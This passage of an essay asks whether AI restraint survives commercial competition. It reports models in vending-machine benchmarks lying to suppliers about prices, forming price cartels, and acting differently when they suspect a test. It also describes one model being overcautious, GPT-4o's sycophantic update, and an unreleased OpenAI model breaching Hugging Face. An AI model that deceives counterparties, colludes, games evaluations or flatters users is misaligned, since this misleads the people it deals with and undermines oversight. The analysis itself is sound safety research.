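Models that Andon Labs regards as honest are at both the top and the bottom of this list. For much of 2026 the leaders were less scrupulous. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 far outearned its rivals while coordinating prices and avoiding refunds. GPT-6 Astra then took first place without lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary to win. But the ranking doesn't show how much dishonesty helps, because the models also differ in skill.

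Individual lies can clearly be profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier, which had no way to check the claim, matched the invented price. For a machine that sells 20 sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add up to more than $2,500 a year, over a quarter of Opus 5.5's average final balance.

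Other apparent disadvantages of honesty turn out to have different causes. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and its average when running a business alone was 17% lower than Opus 5's. Refusing to collude can't have caused that difference, because there were no rivals to fix prices with.

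The two leading models differ in price as well as honesty. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated profits were real, Astra would be $381 ahead after fees, well within the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score. A buyer who cared only about money would have little reason to prefer either, and one with a small budget would choose Sol, the model that lies. Measuring the cost of honesty directly would require running the same model with and without an instruction to negotiate honestly.

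### Price-fixing among rivals

In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. This version tests how restraint fares against rivals that lack it, the situation that the argument from competition concerns.

In five games in June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 when the two competed, even though only GPT-5.5 refunded customers for faulty items. When each model ran a business alone, Opus 4.7 earned 45% more.

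One explanation is that a cartel can help those who stay out of it. Andon Labs observed that customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option. If two machines raise the price of a soda to $3 and the third keeps it at $2.50, the third gets most of the sales. A model that refuses to join then profits from its rivals' collusion. This advantage would disappear if every rival also refused, and five games are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

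Later games were less favorable to restraint. According to TechFeed's summary of an article on a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200. The article's headline was about Opus 5 colluding to win, but Opus 5 came second in that round. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games with an average of $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 at $8,094 and Grok 4.7 at $7,930. All three lied to suppliers. Grok 4.7 also deceived its rivals, while Opus 5.5 refused to collude, yet the two finished within $200 of each other.

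The arena also removes one of honesty's main commercial advantages, because the models compete under human pseudonyms and can't recognize a rival that cheated in an earlier game. Real suppliers talk to one another, so if a company is known for inventing quotes, they may not believe its genuine ones either.

Some models behave differently because they suspect a test. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so because it feared a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation", later tried it anyway, and considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated. Good conduct that depends on fear of a penalty may not last in a market that nobody monitors.

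Suspicion of being tested can also make a model too cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth on a vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recalled the paper that describes the benchmark and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A buyer who looked only at the ranking might blame the safety training, but the small orders had no safety benefit.

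Too little restraint is more dangerous than too much. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly in security tests and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Those models weren't competing for customers, so such behavior can arise without commercial rivalry.

### Losing the least money

In December 2026, Andon Labs moved the contest to real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents could advertise, build websites and take payments, but the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

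All 15 companies in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Based on the individual results, Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 and Gemini lost $256. Fable 5.2's companies made 11 of the contest's 12 sales.

Caution was a winning strategy here only because the contest ended after 77 hours. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and come first. New companies usually spend money before they earn any, and an investor choosing among these agents might well prefer the one that found customers. A restrained optimizer is meant to do the job well and then stop, which Astra did not do. The results, which came six months after Petersson's remark about the vending machine, also reflect poorly on full automation.

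### An update that users liked

A clearer commercial case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were geared toward pleasing users instead of helping them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on April 28.

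OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

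Most of OpenAI's tests failed to detect the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, based on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

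Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior plainly contradicted the company's own published rules, which have a section against sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't describe an attempt to make people spend more time with ChatGPT. But flattery can raise both a model's ratings and its use, so a company that relies on those numbers can train a model to flatter people without intending to.

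The GPT-4o episode was a real case of over-optimization, although the model was an ordinary product and not a restrained optimizer. User approval was the proxy objective, and the older reward signal limited how far training optimized for it. The A/B test supports the premise that buyers prefer the less restrained system, at least at first. OpenAI's response counts against the premise that such systems come to dominate. The company monitored the full release for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday evening and began restoring the old version on Monday.

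This correction was unusually easy. Flattery appears in the conversation itself, so users could recognize it without an investigation, whereas an agent's lies to suppliers would be much harder to catch. OpenAI also had the previous version ready, and the full rollback took about a day.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned more hands-on testing and an early trial for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would change its training methods to steer the model away from flattery. If OpenAI keeps the first promise, it will sometimes hold back a version that users prefer, which will make it less competitive. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, it could probably withstand this more easily than a start-up could.

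### Assertive cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, deliberately made its cars less timid. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a pedestrian describes a Waymo that started accelerating as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic, because cars that are too passive disrupt everyone else.

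EVMagz reports that the cars now hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and accelerate faster when overtaking. The Journal documented illegal U-turns and "California stops", in which a car rolls through a stop sign. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes.

Ludwick gave traffic as the reason and didn't mention passengers leaving for a rival, so Waymo may not have dropped restraint in order to grow, although it looks that way. A car that waits too long at a junction blocks the drivers behind it and may tempt them to do something dangerous. Waymo's original caution was therefore a proxy for safety that the company may have pursued too far.

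Timid driving also has little to do with how hard a system optimizes. A car that searches for the best route and speed will still drive timidly if its score includes a heavy penalty for risk. Waymo could make such a car more assertive by reducing the penalty, and the car would still be a maximizer. Waymo's change is evidence that companies adjust caution when it gets in the way of growth, and the maker of a restrained optimizer would be tempted to do the same.

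Waymo's safety record is very good, but it doesn't show whether the change to a more assertive driving style was safe. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports 96% fewer injury-causing crashes at intersections. Both figures compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not its assertive cars with the earlier timid ones. If human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars have 9. If the new style raised that to 12, an increase of a third, the company could still advertise 88% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also planned a voluntary software recall over its cars' behavior near school buses, though that problem may be unrelated to the new style.

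Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively its driver-assistance software drives. The styles have ranged from "Chill" to "Assertive" and, since late 2025, have included one called "Mad Max". In 2022, the company recalled about 54,000 cars because some settings allowed them to roll slowly through all-way stops when the software detected nobody nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by this. It disabled rolling stops with a software update but kept the assertive setting.

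A choice of driving styles makes restraint easy to sell, since cautious and impatient customers can buy the same car. It also lets the user, rather than the designer, decide how restrained the car is, much as a user can turn some AI systems into maximizers by requesting a high enough total. Other people on the road have no say in that decision. Crash rates for each setting would be hard to interpret, because impatient drivers probably prefer the assertive settings.

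### Who punishes excess

In these cases, companies dropped restraint when it caused a measurable delay or inconvenience, just as reasoning teams dropped the KL penalty when it slowed training. Pressure to restore it came from different people and took different amounts of time to work. OpenAI reversed its update within days. Tesla's rolling stops lasted more than a year before the recall, and by 2025 reporters were describing similar behavior in Waymo's cars.

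The corrections were also narrow. Tesla removed one maneuver and kept the assertive setting. OpenAI went back to a model it had also trained partly on what users like. Neither company's customers began to demand systems that optimize less in general. Each correction depended on someone noticing the excess, whereas the supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented price did not know the quote was false.

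These cases are stronger evidence that buyers notice restraint than that unrestrained systems take over. El and Zou's audiences and OpenAI's test users both favored the more optimized system when they saw only its immediate output. Results over longer periods varied, and GPT-6 Astra's lead in the solo vending contest is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency for dishonest systems to win.

The record is skewed in both directions. An agent that deceives people successfully may never appear in the news, so public cases exaggerate how often agents that go too far get caught. The news also leaves out restrained products that companies abandoned before release and cautious systems that simply work. The vending contests avoid part of this problem because Andon Labs can read every message a model sends, but they are limited because no participant has to keep doing business with the winner.

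## How far restraint resembles an alignment tax, and who would pay it

In the vending contests, a model that holds back bears the whole loss, as in the fourth premise of the argument from competition. People who work on AI safety usually call such losses an alignment tax. The term only partly fits restraint, because developers normally make up for an alignment tax by spending more on computing, and the extra computing can undo the restraint.

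### Three kinds of tax

Yudkowsky coined the term "alignment tax", and Paul Christiano popularized it. In a 2019 talk, Christiano described two responses to the tax. One is to make companies and governments willing to pay it, so that they hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that companies already build. The tax can range from zero, when nobody has a reason to use the unaligned system, to total, when alignment destroys all performance and the only alternative to an unaligned system is to have none.

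In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described taxes that roughly match Kokotajlo's performance, cost and date competition. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version. A *development tax* is what the developer spends on researchers, computing and human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it. Leike's example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could repeat it in three.

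Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs, while answering, to match the unaligned one. If it catches up only by always drawing two answers and returning the better one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, it draws three extra answers on those tasks, for a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which also counts the answer that the model would have drawn anyway.)

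Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because companies that build on AI models can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those competitors. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

Leike suggests that a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to win customers. If alignment research for a new AI system would cost 1% of its development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Alignment research may therefore be the easiest place to use a restrained optimizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 draws per answer, which is near the top of Leike's range.

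### Two measurements

Alignment training made InstructGPT better for most uses, so its alignment tax there was negative. On prompts from OpenAI's testing page, people on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The early InstructGPT lost some ability in translation and question answering, but OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

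This result is encouraging for alignment but is weak evidence about restraint. GPT-3 only continued the text it was given, so a model trained to answer questions was an obvious improvement. OpenAI made that improvement by optimizing the model further, toward answers that people approved of. Restraint, by contrast, has a negative tax when a rival has optimized so far that its quality has started to fall.

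Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes changes that OpenAI made after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a developer applied the same overhead to customers' answers, and computing made up half of the price, the price would have to rise by 10%, the level that worried Leike. But monitoring doesn't change the model's abilities, so the figure doesn't show how much alignment training reduces performance. OpenAI also accepted the overhead just after a breach, when the need for monitoring was unusually clear.

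### When more computing removes the restraint

Leike's measure assumes that extra computing can restore performance without weakening the alignment. That is reasonable for a chatbot that has become slightly worse at translation, because generating two translations and keeping the better one can at most double the chance of any particular bad answer.

A quantilizer's safety measure is its limit on how strongly it selects among plans. Suppose a quantilizer and its rival draw plans from the same source, but the quantilizer picks from the top 1% and the rival from the top one-millionth. To catch up by searching more, the quantilizer would need 10,000 times as many draws, an alignment tax of 999,900%. It would then be the same system as its rival, and its developer would have spent heavily on computing to remove the restraint.

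The developer would do better to spend the money on improving the source of plans. In the earlier example with normally distributed savings, the average plan saves $50,000, and the quantilizer is $22,800 behind its rival. If the developer has the system imitate better purchasing managers, whose average plan saves $72,800, the quantilizer catches up without any change to q. In Leike's terms, this replaces a performance tax with a development tax. The spending improves the restrained product, but it closes the gap only while the developer keeps the source to itself, because a rival with the same source would be $22,800 ahead again.

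Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests asking first whether the tax is infinite. It is if an unsafe AI could find and carry out plans that a safe one couldn't, however much extra time, money or computing power the safe one had. A quantilizer's tax is infinite in this sense because it can never choose a plan that its source would never produce. MONA has a similar limit, since extra computing power would not have persuaded an overseer to approve AlphaGo's surprising move.

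If the tax is infinite, Byrnes next asks whether the safe AI would also be too weak to do superhuman research on AI safety. An AI that could do such research could help people build something better, so an infinite tax on other tasks might be tolerable. Byrnes would reject any proposal that fails both tests. Quantilizers fail the first and are borderline on the second. A quantilizer that imitates safety researchers and keeps the top 1% produces the kind of idea those researchers have one time in a hundred. A large supply of such ideas would be valuable, but it might lack any that no researcher would ever have had.

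### A tax that changes with capability

An alignment tax measured today may not last. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt plots the safety spending a technology needs, as a percentage of capabilities spending, against how capable the technology is. Some safety problems have a lasting solution that costs little to apply, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, such as computer security, need new work as the technology advances. Most problems involve some of both.

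Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can't do much damage, then rise to a peak while people are still working out how to make the technology safe, and then settle at a lower level. Developers would find it harder to coordinate if the peak were sudden or long, and hardest if it were high. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, paying it should be relatively easy, but a tax of 1,000 times the spending on capabilities would require very serious coordination. For AI, Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

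The performance tax on a quantilizer with a fixed q may never fall, because its rivals can keep searching harder. If a rival moves from the top one in a million plans to the top one in a trillion, its $22,800 lead grows to about $45,000. With uniformly distributed quality, the lead stays at about half a percent. In the Pareto case, the rival's average rises from 2,000 to 2 million, while the quantilizer's stays at 20. These figures assume that the rival's scores remain accurate, which becomes less likely as it searches harder.

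A developer could defend restraint more easily as a temporary measure for the most dangerous period than as a permanent one. Small yearly losses would have less time to compound, and the restraint could end once someone found a better way to align powerful systems.

### Rivals who divide their spending

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete for a prize while risking a disaster that would hurt them all. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

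performance = B × (computing for performance)<sup>β</sup>

safety = A × (computing for safety)<sup>α</sup> × performance<sup>−θ</sup>.

The exponents α and β describe how quickly the returns to each kind of spending grow, while A and B describe how productive that spending is. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so a high θ means a high tax. Safety is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses an amount d if there is one.

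Jensen and colleagues searched by computer for equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. They checked their conclusions at many settings of the model but did not prove them.

The main effect of competition is still visible in their equations. Suppose safety is no harder at high performance (θ = 0) and both kinds of spending pay off equally quickly (α = β). A developer's best division then satisfies

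safety spending / performance spending = h(w + d) / (w(1 − w)),

where w is its chance of winning and h is its own chance of causing a disaster. With two evenly matched developers, d = 1 and h = 10%, the ratio is 0.6, so each puts 38% of its computing into safety. At the same disaster risk, a developer with a 95% chance of winning would put in 80%. It has little left to gain from better performance, but it could still lose the prize to a disaster.

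Jensen and colleagues found that a sponsor can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small by giving one developer a large enough subsidy, because the others can no longer compete. They note that this result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted better performance for its own sake would have a reason to keep spending on it after its rivals had fallen behind.

Smaller subsidies can backfire. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that safety can be especially low when one developer has a small lead, since those behind may cut safety to catch up. Even subsidizing the more careful developer can increase the danger. In many cases where one developer expected to lose more from a disaster, it was better to subsidize the other, because the careful developer cut its safety only a little when its rival got the money, whereas the less careful one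 would have cut a lot. A donor who covers a restrained developer's losses could therefore make that developer's competitors more reckless.

Cheaper computing can raise or lower safety. If every developer doubles both kinds of spending, safety changes by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues found that when identical developers compete, a higher price for computing improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

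The model treats safety as something a developer produces with computing power, which fits testing or alignment research better than a limit on search. A quantilizer corresponds most closely to a high θ, since any performance it gains by searching harder directly weakens its protection. If that match is right, cheap computing makes restraint harder to maintain. The model also includes only the developers, so it leaves out most of the harm that a real disaster would do.

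According to Jensen's summary, changing prices is probably not a promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, but only if an auditor can tell whether a system is safe.

### A cheap setting or a checkable one

Byrnes compares safety measures to a dial that runs from "more safe but less capable" to "less safe but more capable". For example, developers can test a model for longer before release, ask people to approve more of its plans, or restrict its access to money and the internet. Byrnes thinks such tradeoffs are inevitable and that some ambitious, competitive or desperate people will give up safety for capability. A low alignment tax would help, as would developers' own wish to keep their AI under control. Byrnes also includes some law or agreement, but leaves it for other people to devise.

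The researcher Koen Holtman objected to Byrnes's view that the lower the tax, the better. Holtman argued that a law or agreement works only if someone can detect a developer breaking it, so whether outsiders can check a setting matters more than whether its tax is low. He considered the burden on selfish developers secondary because they will complain about any rule. Byrnes added checkability as a consideration but held that the tax still matters, since more people will evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%, and no enforcement is perfect.

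Holtman's point matters especially for restraint because a restrained agent and a maximizer may behave identically until a chance for fraud arises, so an inspector would need to look inside the system or at its records to tell them apart before then.

Some restraints are fairly easy to inspect. With access to both a model and its reference model, an inspector can estimate the KL divergence between them by sampling conversations from the model. If the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a conversation has a standard deviation of 5, 1,000 conversations are enough to estimate the divergence to within about 0.3. For best-of-N, the inspector can check computing records, because a system that draws 10,000 answers instead of the permitted 100 uses about 100 times as much computing. That check fails if the developer has trained a student model on the selected answers, because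 the student needs only one draw. A target set by the user is the easiest to inspect, but the user can change it after the inspection.

A setting can be easy to check and still give poor protection. The teacher that silenced its student stayed within a KL limit of 10, so an inspector would have passed it.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why developers might adopt such a measure anyway. A developer that shares a safety advocate's concerns will choose whatever reduces risk most for a given loss of usefulness. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose whatever satisfies them, and being easy to understand and verify may then matter more. Redwood therefore recommends judging proposals in such cases by how feasible it is to get companies to adopt them. The version of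 restraint most likely to become a rule may thus differ from the safest one.

### What developers promise about rivals

In its first safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

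Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are meeting the same standard.

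OpenAI reserved a similar right in its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

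If two developers both followed the last condition, they could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because neither could go as low as the other. A third developer with no such rule could still lead both to lower their standards almost to its own. The clause may also change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, still applied the framework to a new model.

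These policies partly support the argument from competition, since two leading developers say their safety measures may depend on what rivals do. But the measures protect against severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. Neither company has promised to limit how hard its models search for a high score.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers sometimes accept a loss voluntarily. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months,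 a six-week delay could halve its lead.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a time-to-deployment tax in Leike's terms, and it falls on Anthropic. It seems to delay dangerous AI by much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is this small partly because Anthropic is continuing its other research in the meantime. The estimate also leaves out improvements in security and alignment, which were Anthropic's main purpose and could be worth much more than three days.

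Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all developers. Two groups have estimated the effects.

| Waiting period | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
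| 60 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures in the second row cover the full 60-to-90-day range. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues during the waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their rough agreement with Lifland isn't independent support.

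Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up when it pauses training. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. OpenAI has also said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

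A developer can recover some of the loss by attracting people who value caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not. Recruitment could reward restraint, but only if candidates can see it, so Holtman's problem applies here too.

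Discussing earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could credibly show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

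### Legal limits and liability

No law appears to limit how hard an AI system may optimize. The main laws on advanced AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, draw on company safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced. They mostly require developers to assess serious risks, disclose their precautions and report incidents, all of which a company can do while selling a system designed to optimize fully. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the requirements in California and Europe.

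These laws also tend to decide which models they cover by the amount of computing used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of training just as developers were turning to reasoning at the time of use. This matters for restraint because a company that draws a million answers to every question and returns the best one optimizes far harder than a company that draws ten, yet both may use the same model, trained with the same amount of computing.

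Amodei's proposals would go further and let the government block a model's release, or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government could then reject an AI agent for pursuing its goal too hard. But it would need a standard for how much restraint is enough, and Lifland expects such decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. The proposed waiting period would limit how soon a developer can use a model for research, but not how hard the model optimizes.

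The law already punishes some results of over-optimization, such as fraud and price-fixing, and liability can make someone pay for restraint when the harm is small enough to insure. Suppose an insurer covers the manufacturer's losses from faulty parts, which come to $100,000 a year with the unrestrained purchasing agent and nothing with the restrained one. The insurer would have to charge at least $100,000 more to cover the unrestrained agent, which is more than the extra $60,000 that agent saves on invoices. The manufacturer would therefore choose the restrained agent even if it never traced any faulty parts. But the insurer would need to know which agent buys such parts.

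Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion sells a system with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $50 million on a restraint that removed the whole risk. Byrnes adds that insurers may be unable to price an unprecedented disaster, that expensive compulsory insurance could drive developers to other countries, and that the worst disasters would leave nobody to sue. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think it can't ensure safety without regulation.
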